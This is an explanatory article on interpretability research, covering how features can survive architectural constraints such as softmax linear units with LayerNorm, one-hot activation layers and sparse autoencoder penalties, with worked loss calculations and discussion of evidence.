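# How trained networks get around architectural interpretability constraints

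## What an interpretability constraint is and what counts as evading it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a score that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on example data. Because people don't choose the weights by hand, engineers know every arithmetic operation a trained network performs but not what the intermediate numbers represent. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they represent.

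Most interpretability research analyses a trained network with outside tools. A smaller line of work changes the network before training, in the hope that people can read its parts directly. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs and sets a causal criterion. The readable components must lie on the path that produces the output, so that altering a component alters the output.

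An interpretability constraint is a restriction a designer places on a network's architecture or training to make its internal units readable. The designer might let only a few units be active at once, or force every prediction through a list of named concepts. A network evades the constraint when it satisfies the restriction as written but still carries information in a form that is hard to read. "Evasion" describes that outcome and implies no intent, since nothing in the training procedure represents the designer's aims.

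### Features, neurons and the residual stream

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "text in base64" (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Each layer of a network holds its current state as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors. The more strongly the property is present, the further the vector extends in that direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this picture as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples. They also require more than correlation, in that raising or suppressing a feature should change what the network does.

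A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, but only in layers where something singles out the individual coordinates. This is usually a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, such as the function that replaces every negative number with zero. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if only linear operations surround a vector, one can multiply it by any invertible matrix $M$ and fold $M^{-1}$ into the next set of weights. The network's output stays the same, but every coordinate now has a different meaning, so it makes little sense to ask what coordinate 17 of such a vector represents. A nonlinearity removes this freedom and makes it plausible, though not certain, that features will line up with single neurons.

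The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains both sorts of vector. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one token at a time: they expand the running vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinearity and project the result back. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream is

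$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention layer's addition. The MLP layers have neurons in the strict sense. The residual stream has none, because no operation on it singles out its coordinates. A designer who restricts neurons has therefore restricted only part of the network, and the part left alone is the one through which all the layers communicate.

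### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many interpretability constraints are meant to make each neuron stand for one thing. In ordinary networks, a single neuron often responds to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite the neuron contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle visual quality common to all three. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small transformer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

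Researchers call a neuron that responds to several features polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it especially hard to study circuits, the small sets of connected units that account for one behaviour of a model. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, and Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider those relations one at a time.

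Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three features in a two-dimensional space cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a reading of one will pick up part of another when both are active. This error is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to use superposition despite interference when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

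Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, however. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, where feature A raises both neurons equally and feature B raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so a rotation recovers the two features exactly and there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models where only one neuron fires at a time, which makes superposition impossible.

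Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to inspect, as in the residual stream. Superposition and polysemanticity can therefore each occur without the other. This matters for judging a constraint, because a designer may eliminate superposition from a layer and still have neurons that mix unrelated inputs, or may stop neurons in one layer from mixing them while superposition continues in an adjacent part of the network.

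A neuron that looks polysemantic may track a single property for which people have no word. Elhage and colleagues say in *Softmax Linear Units* that they cannot rule this out, though they think an accidental grouping of features is the simpler explanation. To be worthwhile, a constraint also has to improve on the ordinary, unconstrained network, which is more readable than the examples above suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that researchers train to pull features apart.

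### What a designer can restrict

The mildest intervention changes the activation function, the nonlinearity that turns a neuron's input into its output. Softmax linear units (SoLU), for example, make large values in a layer suppress small ones. A stricter constraint limits how many neurons may be active on any one input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the largest activations in each MLP layer, and its neurons reach 0.866 on an automated score of interpretability. The strictest version, a "one-hot" layer, allows only one active neuron at a time.

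A designer can also make the connections sparse instead of the activations. In the weight-sparse transformers that Barez and colleagues discuss, training sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every optimization step. The fraction of weights kept falls during training, to under one per cent in the most extreme settings. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and the circuit behind a given behaviour becomes small enough to draw.

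Concept bottleneck models restrict what a model's intermediate variables mean rather than how many there are. One part of the model, $g$, maps the input to a set of human-named concepts $c$, and another part, $f$, maps those concepts to the answer. A model that identifies birds, for example, would first predict wing colour and beak shape. Accuracy tends to be lower because a fixed list of concepts rarely covers everything useful for the task, so some designers give $f$ a second input $z$ with no prescribed meaning, and the answer becomes $f(c, z)$. Gao and colleagues class these hybrids as designs that give up some structural fidelity to gain capability.

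All these restrictions stand in for what the designer wants, which is a network that people can understand. No one has a formula for understandability that a training procedure could apply, but the number of active neurons or nonzero weights can be measured and enforced. Gao and colleagues warn that such measures are unreliable indicators of human interpretability, because a feature may be sparse and still mix several meanings.

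Gradient descent favours legibility only to the extent that the architectural restriction, or some term in the loss, enforces it. At each step, it computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Suppose two settings of the weights both satisfy the restriction, but only one is legible. If their losses are equal, nothing in the procedure favours the legible one. If the illegible setting has the lower loss, training tends towards it.

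Sparse autoencoders offer a compact illustration, which Barez and colleagues describe. An autoencoder of this type receives a vector $h$ from some layer of a network and tries to rebuild it as $Dz$, where $z$ lists how active each feature is and the columns of the matrix $D$ are the features' directions. Its loss is

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

that is, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, weighted by $\lambda$. The designer adds the penalty so that only a few features will be active at once. But divide every entry of $z$ by ten and multiply every column of $D$ by ten. The product $Dz$ has not changed, the penalty has fallen to a tenth, and exactly as many features are active as before. Training can go on collecting this reward with no gain in sparsity whatever. The remedy is to fix the length of the columns of $D$, which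 closes the loophole because the shrunken activations then no longer rebuild $h$.

Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider pattern that superposition results from "architectural permissiveness" and is not inevitable in deep networks, so a designer can limit it in advance. They are right up to a point, but a transformer is permissive in many places, and a rule for one of them doesn't restrict the others. The one-hot result is another reason to doubt their optimism, because the rule there eliminates superposition but the neurons remain hard to read.

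### Three tests of evasion

People may still be unable to read a constrained network even if it has not evaded the constraint. The constraint may have been too weak to restrict the network, or the task may depend on properties that have no everyday name. Three tests help tell these situations apart.

A network passes the compliance test if it meets the constraint by the constraint's own measure, such as the number of active neurons or nonzero weights, or whether the final predictor receives only the named concepts. If it doesn't pass, the constraint has simply failed.

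The route test requires evidence that information or computation uses a route the constraint left free. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some fact from the suspect part of the network. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Intervention provides stronger evidence because it can link the information to the network's behaviour through a change in the output. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the activations of chosen components with reference values, such as their averages or their values on an altered input, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how much the output changes.

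The blocking test checks whether closing the route raises the loss. If it does, the network's performance depended on the route, and the constraint hurts performance more than it appeared to. Blocking a route in a trained network can exaggerate its importance, because the later layers were trained on what arrives through it. Training a new network with the route closed from the start gives a fairer estimate, since the new network can adapt. Even then, the blocked component may have had other uses. A normalization layer, for instance, also stabilizes training, so removing it could raise the loss for reasons unrelated to concealed features.

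A null result needs just as much care, because if two units carry the same information, removing either one may not change the loss. Barez and colleagues name redundant pathways as one reason researchers seldom show that a circuit is both strictly necessary for a behaviour (the behaviour degrades without it) and sufficient (the circuit alone reproduces it). They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. The remainder might be noise, or it might be the computation that the constraint was supposed to reveal.

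Some designs pass all three of these tests. For others, the published experiments cover only one or two, most often because nobody has closed the suspected route and retrained the network, so the evidence of evasion is weaker.

### Five routes

The known ways round a constraint fall mostly under five headings.

- Rescaling by normalization: LayerNorm, an operation that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, restores the size of a vector that the constraint had shrunk.
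- Very small activations: neurons that look inactive carry information in values close to zero.
- Superposition in the residual stream: overlapping features persist in the running vector, where a rule about neurons does not apply.
- Redundant units: a concept spreads over several units or has several copies, so that no one unit accounts for it.
- Unconstrained side pathways: a bypass takes information from input to output without passing through the constrained part.

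A network can combine these routes. A very small activation has little effect on later layers unless something enlarges it, as the LayerNorm after the activation function does in SoLU models. A network can also evade the constraint without a separate route, by putting extra information in the unit that the designer meant people to read. For example, a one-hot neuron can fire for several unrelated inputs, or the predicted value of a named concept can carry information beyond the concept itself.

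## Softmax linear units: features hidden in small activations and restored by normalization

In June 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic changed one function in a transformer to make its MLP neurons easier to read. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues explain that they had already worked out how small transformers without MLP layers operate, but after considerable effort still understood very little about the first MLP layer of any model. They suspected superposition, and thought they could either train a model that has less of it or pull the features apart after training. They chose the first approach because they expected preventing superposition to be easier than undoing it.

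The model also had to perform well. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone can make a network interpretable if any loss of performance is acceptable, for example by replacing it with a linear regression. If networks benefit from superposition, removing it should make the model worse. The team therefore looked for a change that would discourage polysemantic neurons with little or no increase in the loss.

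### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is approximately $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1, so GeLU scales each neuron's input by an amount that depends on that input alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x * \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}.$$

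Here $x$ is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and $*$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Softmax turns the inputs into positive shares that add up to one. Because it exponentiates the inputs, a somewhat larger input gets a much larger share.

Each neuron's output now depends on every other neuron in the layer. If the inputs are (4, 1, 4, 1), the outputs are roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the two large entries split nearly all of the softmax weight between them. Neuroscientists call this kind of competition lateral inhibition.

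The competition between neurons shrinks a feature more if its direction spreads over several of them. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) represents a feature on one neuron. SoLU gives that neuron a share of 0.95, so the vector's length only falls from 4 to about 3.8. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) represents a feature spread over all four neurons. SoLU turns it into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and its length falls from 2 to 0.63. It loses a larger fraction of its length partly because it starts out shorter, but even (2, −2, 2, −2), which is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes out with a length of only about 1.4.

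The effect is much larger in a real layer, which has far more than four neurons. When all the inputs to a layer of 1,000 neurons are close to zero, each neuron's share is about one thousandth, so the whole vector shrinks to about a thousandth of its size. A feature encoded in such small activations has hardly any influence on later layers. Training should therefore tend to give important features their own neurons.

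SoLU weakens features that are spread across many neurons but does not rule them out. Their activations are small but not zero, and their relative sizes still carry information. Whether the rest of the network can use that information depends on what happens to these activations next.

### What LayerNorm restores

When SoLU was the only change, the neurons seemed much easier to read, but the models did only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The superposition hypothesis predicts this drop in performance, which was greater in larger models than in small ones.

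Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm immediately after SoLU because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and help optimization. This removed the performance penalty. They trained models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The two kinds of model usually differed in loss by no more than about 0.01 nats (the unit in which they measure prediction error), against totals of 1.6 to 3. Overall scores on seven benchmarks were also similar, though SoLU models did better at arithmetic and ordinary models did better on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Training slowed by less than one per cent. SoLU with LayerNorm therefore seemed to make neurons more readable with almost no loss of performance or training speed.

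Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe LayerNorm geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation rescales what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. Every output therefore has that length, however long or short the input was. (LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Both are the same for every input, so the calculations below leave them out.)

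Multiplying a vector by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its mean and its standard deviation by $\alpha$ too, and the factor cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x) = \mathrm{LN}(x).$$

The denominator in softmax, $\sum_j \exp(x_j)$, is just such a factor. It differs from token to token, but on any one token all the neurons share it. So

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x * \exp(x)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x * \exp(x)).$$

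The next layer receives the same input it would without the softmax denominator. The denominator's effect is visible only in the neuron activations before LayerNorm, which is where Elhage and colleagues read them. They mention that one could train a model with $x * \exp(x)$ and switch to SoLU afterwards to save a little computation. The switch would change the activations before LayerNorm but not the model's predictions.

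The two example vectors show how completely LayerNorm reverses the change in size.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |

After SoLU, the first vector is six times as long as the second. LayerNorm then makes them equally long and restores the second to exactly what it was before SoLU.

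LayerNorm can't always restore small activations. If all the entries of a vector are equal, subtracting the mean leaves nothing to rescale. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so LayerNorm doesn't fully restore an extremely small vector. Rescaling also can't recover a value that is exactly zero, so later TopK models set all but the largest activations to zero.

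Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, a simpler operation that the Llama language models use, would not stop a network from restoring features hidden in small activations. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, but it still divides by the vector's overall size, so the softmax denominator cancels in the same way. This invariance to scale also complicates the circuits that researchers prune from weight-sparse transformers, because removing units can change how much LayerNorm rescales the rest.

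### How much more readable the neurons became

To find out whether SoLU had helped, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones that had 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Some of the authors then judged 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets of text in which it fired strongly, with shades of red showing how strongly it fired on each token. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings.

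In the models with up to 40 layers, the evaluators found an explanation for about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons and 35 per cent of ordinary ones. The gap was similar at all four of these sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers (50 billion parameters), the figures were 42 and 33 per cent, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognize. They also say that something about very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect, but they could not tell which explanation was right.

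They also trained a 16-layer model with the additional LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 60 neurons, but it suggests that LayerNorm alone accounts for some of the improvement.

Looking through the SoLU models informally, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons of kinds they had not been able to find before. One neuron in a one-layer model fires on base64 text. Its output weights make more random-looking strings of mixed-case letters likelier and common English words less likely, which fits what it responds to. In larger models, three early neurons respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer fires on numbers only when they count people. The improvement in interpretability was especially clear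 in the early layers, where almost nothing had made sense before.

### What remains at low activations

Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU creates two tiers of features. First-tier features line up with single neurons and dominate a layer's activations whenever they are present. Second-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active, because LayerNorm then enlarges them. Elhage and colleagues describe these second-tier features as "smuggled" through SoLU in small activations.

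The example vectors show why the two tiers would behave this way. If both features are active on one token, the input is (5, −1, 1, −1), which SoLU and LayerNorm turn into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). The third entry now differs from its neighbours by 0.01, whereas the spread feature's high and low entries differed by 2 when it was active alone. The strong neuron makes the standard deviation so large that dividing by it leaves almost no trace of the spread feature.

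LayerNorm therefore cancels SoLU's penalty on a token where every neuron has a small activation, but strong and weak neurons on the same token still compete. This can explain how readable neurons and superposition exist in the same layer. It also means that features spread across many neurons must seldom occur together with strong features, either because they are rare or because the two are well separated.

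Features spread across many neurons can get through the larger models more easily. Elhage and colleagues trained these models on several processors at once and split each layer's neurons into groups, applying softmax and LayerNorm to each group separately. A strongly active neuron therefore suppresses only the other neurons in its own group, and a feature can still pass through a group that has little other activity.

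To look for features hidden in small activations, *Softmax Linear Units* collected examples across each neuron's full range of activation, both before and after LayerNorm, instead of only the examples that activated it most. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples didn't fit the neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before it, and most of these were weak activations.

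One author then looked more closely at a single neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fitted that description. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The rescaling would produce this pattern, since LayerNorm enlarges activations most on tokens where the whole vector is small. But he did the sorting informally and knew which examples were which. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the result, although they thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

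The check shows that the next layer receives unrelated activity, but only an intervention could show whether that layer uses it. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) attempted one on a one-layer SoLU model at a hackathon, in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They worked from a list of experiments suggested by Neel Nanda, who had contributed to the SoLU work.

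They first measured how much LayerNorm enlarges the activations on different inputs. The factor varied, as the smuggling account requires, since a constant factor would enlarge weak and strong vectors equally. When the prompt was one word repeated, the factor grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. With random words, it peaked at about 15 tokens and fell steadily beyond 25.

Bagiński and colleagues found no evidence that weak activations carried important information. They took the smallest 10 per cent of activations before LayerNorm, ablated the corresponding values after it, and recorded how much the loss changed. None of the small activations stood out as having a large effect. They also looked for positions where the layer mattered to the prediction but no single neuron was very active. LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations there any more than it did at random positions.

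These results count only slightly against the smuggling account. Bagiński and colleagues warn that they worked quickly and did not check their results carefully, and they leave the question unresolved. Their graphs also compare individual activations, whereas a feature spread over hundreds of neurons may survive the removal of any one of them. A better test would set all the weak activations on a token to zero together, before LayerNorm, and measure how much the loss rises. If the smuggling account is right, the loss should rise much more on tokens where no neuron is strongly active than on tokens where some neuron is.

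### Whether LayerNorm only helped training

Performance fell when SoLU made superposition harder and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible again. Elhage and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, and claim only that hidden features account for "at least part" of the recovery.

LayerNorm might have helped for the more ordinary reason it was originally added, which is to make training easier. Vectors leave SoLU with very different lengths, and gradient descent has more difficulty when the size of a layer's output varies widely from token to token. LayerNorm gives every vector the same length. The SoLU models without it may have performed badly because they were hard to train, in which case the 30 to 50 per cent penalty would be weak evidence of how many features they could represent.

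One way to distinguish the two explanations is to remove LayerNorm after training. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that further training can remove every LayerNorm from all the GPT-2 models (language models that OpenAI released in 2019) with only a small rise in loss, 0.03 for the largest. In those models, LayerNorm apparently matters much more during training than in the finished model. Removing the LayerNorm after SoLU with as little effect would cast serious doubt on the smuggling account, while a rise in loss towards that of a model 30 to 50 per cent smaller would make the account much stronger. The GPT-2 result can't replace this experiment, because those models use GeLU and their LayerNorms do not come directly after the activation function.

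Another control would train a new model with a fixed gain for each neuron in place of the LayerNorm. The next weight matrix could absorb these gains, so they would not let the model represent anything new. Unlike LayerNorm, they also could not enlarge a vector only on the tokens where it is small. If performance still recovered, the benefit would have to come from easier training.

LayerNorm may also contribute to the recovery through its own nonlinearity. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* shows that this nonlinearity increases what a network can compute. Its main theoretical result is that a network only three neurons wide with $L$ LayerNorm layers has a VC dimension of at least $L + 2$, where VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. LayerNorm is more strongly nonlinear when it acts on groups of neurons separately,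 as it does in the larger SoLU models. However, Elhage and colleagues saw no substantial difference in performance from grouping in informal experiments, so the extra nonlinearity from grouping is unlikely to explain much of the recovery. The loss of their 16-layer model with LayerNorm alone would show what LayerNorm adds to an ordinary model, but their loss curves compare only the ordinary and SoLU models.

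The identity proves that a SoLU network can hide features in small activations and restore them through normalization, and the "left/right" neuron suggests that trained models do this to some extent. Nobody has measured how much of the recovered performance depends on it. By the standard of the blocking test, SoLU is a suggestive case. Elhage and colleagues trained models without the normalization, and those models performed worse, but normalization also makes training easier, which may explain some or all of the difference.

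### Why the strongest activations mislead

The human study is also weak because evaluators judged each neuron by the examples that activated it most, which show very little about what it does when weakly active. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had lost confidence in the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning at lower activations too, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly when a designer optimizes for large activations with a single meaning.

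SoLU preserves a neuron's activation when the neuron dominates its layer and shrinks it otherwise, so the snippets that activate a neuron most strongly tend to be those where it stands out. If the neuron also takes part in twenty other features at low activation, none of them appears in the snippets the evaluator reads. The study could therefore report a large improvement in interpretability even if superposition had not changed.

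One of the three evaluators found a larger effect, about 20 per cent against 60, while the others found about 40 against 60. In conversation afterwards, this evaluator seemed to have applied a stricter standard and been less willing to overlook small activations. Elhage and colleagues wondered whether SoLU's advantage might be greater under a stricter definition, but hesitated to conclude that it was. A possible explanation less favourable to SoLU is that the evaluators saw activations from before LayerNorm, when SoLU had already shrunk the weak ones. A strict evaluator would therefore have found fewer small activations to object to in a SoLU model, even if the next layer received just as many.

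The snippets also left out most of the cases that could have disproved an explanation. Evaluators saw text on which the neuron fired, but they saw similar text on which it didn't fire only if both were in the same snippet. They could therefore have mistaken a neuron that responds to only some phrases about music for one that responds to music in general. *Towards Monosemanticity* later examined examples from the full range of activation, partly to avoid the problem of relying on strong activations.

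Even so, the readable neurons are real. The base64 neuron, for example, affects the output in a way that matches its apparent meaning, and that effect doesn't depend on how the evaluators ranked examples. But the 60 per cent figure counts neurons whose strongest activations have a simple explanation, and it overstates the share of the layer's computation that anyone understands. Elhage and colleagues recognized that a researcher who looked only at the values before LayerNorm could miss the spread features entirely and believe that the layer held only the readable ones. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features that had been out of reach.

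### How researchers read the result in 2026

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) credits SoLU with making many more neurons explicable but lists two limits: it helps only with the uncommon models that use it, and it fails on complex neurons in later layers. The first limit is a serious practical one, since a designer has to choose SoLU before training and cannot apply it to an existing model. The second fits the human study only loosely, because that study compared models of different sizes, not early and late layers within a model. Elhage and colleagues also describe readable neurons near the output, including one that fires on the token "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model spell "nappies".

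*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) cites SoLU as an earlier attempt to make units less polysemantic and tries a different restriction. Each unit in its MLP layer computes either "A and B" or "A and not B" from two inputs. A reader therefore knows how each unit combines its inputs, but the design doesn't restrict what those inputs represent. In all but a small number of units, A and B are directions that mix several features.

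Barez and colleagues, who describe the LayerNorm effect as smuggling, draw the most general conclusion. They suggest that restricting one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress information through superposition, and they take this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse. Their table of readable designs lists the displacement of superposition by LayerNorm as SoLU's main limitation. This treats the effect as settled, although Elhage and colleagues had only suspected it.

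The SoLU result supports their point about local restrictions, because the identity holds regardless of why performance recovered. It gives less support to the remedy. The restriction failed because the next operation cancelled it, so a designer could instead restrict the values that the next layer receives. Sparse weights are a different kind of restriction, and the SoLU experiment cannot show whether they make features easier to find.

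## One-hot activations: neurons that stay polysemantic without superposition

SoLU shrank weak activations without removing them, so the next operation could enlarge them again. A one-hot layer prevents this by setting every neuron but one to exactly zero. Two features must then either share a neuron or use different neurons, whose directions are at right angles, so superposition cannot occur. Anthropic researchers trained such models after the SoLU work, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) explains why their neurons could still be polysemantic.

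They had expected that an architecture could probably remove superposition, but that the loss would be much higher. They would have accepted this, because even a poor model with monosemantic neurons would have been useful for research. After a good deal of work, they judged the approach "more fundamentally non-viable" because a neuron with several meanings often gives a lower loss than a neuron with one, even when superposition is impossible. They turned to sparse autoencoders instead. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, attributes their conclusion to "unmanageable loss", but that was the problem they had originally expected.

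A one-hot layer also excludes features that are orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons, because it can't spread a feature over two neurons. But the one-hot constraint doesn't limit which inputs make a neuron fire, so one neuron can fire for several unrelated inputs.

### One neuron and four features

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of that token, $\ln 2$ if it divided its prediction equally between that token and one other, and $\ln 3$ if it divided it equally between that token and two others.

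Bricken and colleagues explain their result with a very small model. Each input contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, all equally common, and each feature determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, so it can make only two different predictions.

Suppose the neuron fires on A alone. When it fires, the model knows the next token and has no loss. On the other three quarters of inputs it has to divide its prediction between three tokens. The average loss is

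$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

Suppose the neuron fires on both A and B. Two tokens remain possible whether or not it fires, so the loss is always $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With this polysemantic neuron, the model can never predict the token with certainty, but its average loss is lower because the monosemantic neuron leaves three features indistinguishable most of the time.

Bricken and colleagues think highly sparse networks in general have this problem. However many neurons a one-hot layer has, letting any one of them fire for more than one feature may still lower the loss. The example simplifies by making the neuron binary. A real neuron's activation can vary in size, and later layers might use the size to tell A from B. The neuron would still be polysemantic, but less information would be lost.

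### How often the neuron should fire

The example extends to any number of features with any frequencies, though Bricken and colleagues don't work out the general case. The extension below keeps their assumptions that exactly one feature is present at a time and that each feature determines its own next token.

Let $F$ be the feature that is present and $S$ the neuron's state, on or off. The entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ measures how uncertain a quantity is. The best the model can do is to predict each token as often as it occurs in the neuron's current state, so its lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about $F$ that remains once $S$ is known. Since the feature fixes the neuron's state, this is a simple difference:

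$$\text{loss} = H(F \mid S) = H(F) - H(S).$$

The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising $H(S)$, which reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ when the neuron fires on half of the inputs. In the example, $H(F) = \ln 4$, and firing on two of the four features gives a loss of $\ln 4 - \ln 2 = \ln 2$.

The formula includes the features' frequencies but not their meanings. Pairing A with B gives the same loss as pairing A with C, even if A is closely related to B and unrelated to C. This is one explanation for why features that share a neuron can be unrelated.

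Rare features do poorly under this rule. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE. The feature is active on 0.02 per cent of tokens, and a binary neuron that fired only on those tokens could lower the average loss by at most about 0.002 nats, compared with up to 0.69 nats for a neuron that fires half the time.

A common feature can reverse the result. If A has probability 0.7 and the other three features have probability 0.1 each, a neuron that fires on A alone gives a loss of $0.3 \ln 3 \approx 0.33$. If the neuron also fires on B, it fires on 80 per cent of inputs, which is further from half, and the loss rises to 0.44. More generally, when one feature is present at least half the time, no other grouping gives a lower loss than a neuron that fires on that feature alone.

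A neuron that fires on B, C and D but not on A also has a loss of 0.33, because it divides the inputs into the same two groups. This neuron is polysemantic, and it fires on only 30 per cent of inputs, compared with 70 per cent for the neuron that fires only on A. If the designer added a penalty for activity, training would favour the polysemantic neuron.

### Why squared error can behave differently

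Bricken and colleagues limit their argument to cross-entropy. They say that under mean squared error, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may reach the same loss, and that for some patterns of feature importance the monosemantic one may be better.

The four-feature example supports them. Suppose the correct output is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. If $s$ equally likely tokens remain, the best prediction gives each of them $1/s$. The cross-entropy is then $\ln s$, and the squared error is $1 - 1/s$. Cross-entropy keeps growing as more features become indistinguishable, but squared error never exceeds 1, so leaving a large group of features unseparated adds comparatively little to it.

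With four equally common features, a neuron that fires on A alone gives a squared error of $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. One that fires on A and B also gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If A is slightly more common (probability 0.34, against 0.22 for each of the others), squared error is lower when the neuron fires on A alone (0.44 against 0.49), but cross-entropy is still lower when it fires on A and B (0.68 against 0.73).

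Experiments on small networks partly support this exception. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with squared-error loss to recover 512 features from an input of only 64 numbers. Changing the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Starting every neuron with a negative bias, which keeps it inactive unless its input is strong, reliably produced mostly monosemantic networks. However, these networks had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, so the loss function was not the only difference from the one-neuron example. Bricken and colleagues add that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to Jermyn and colleagues' task.

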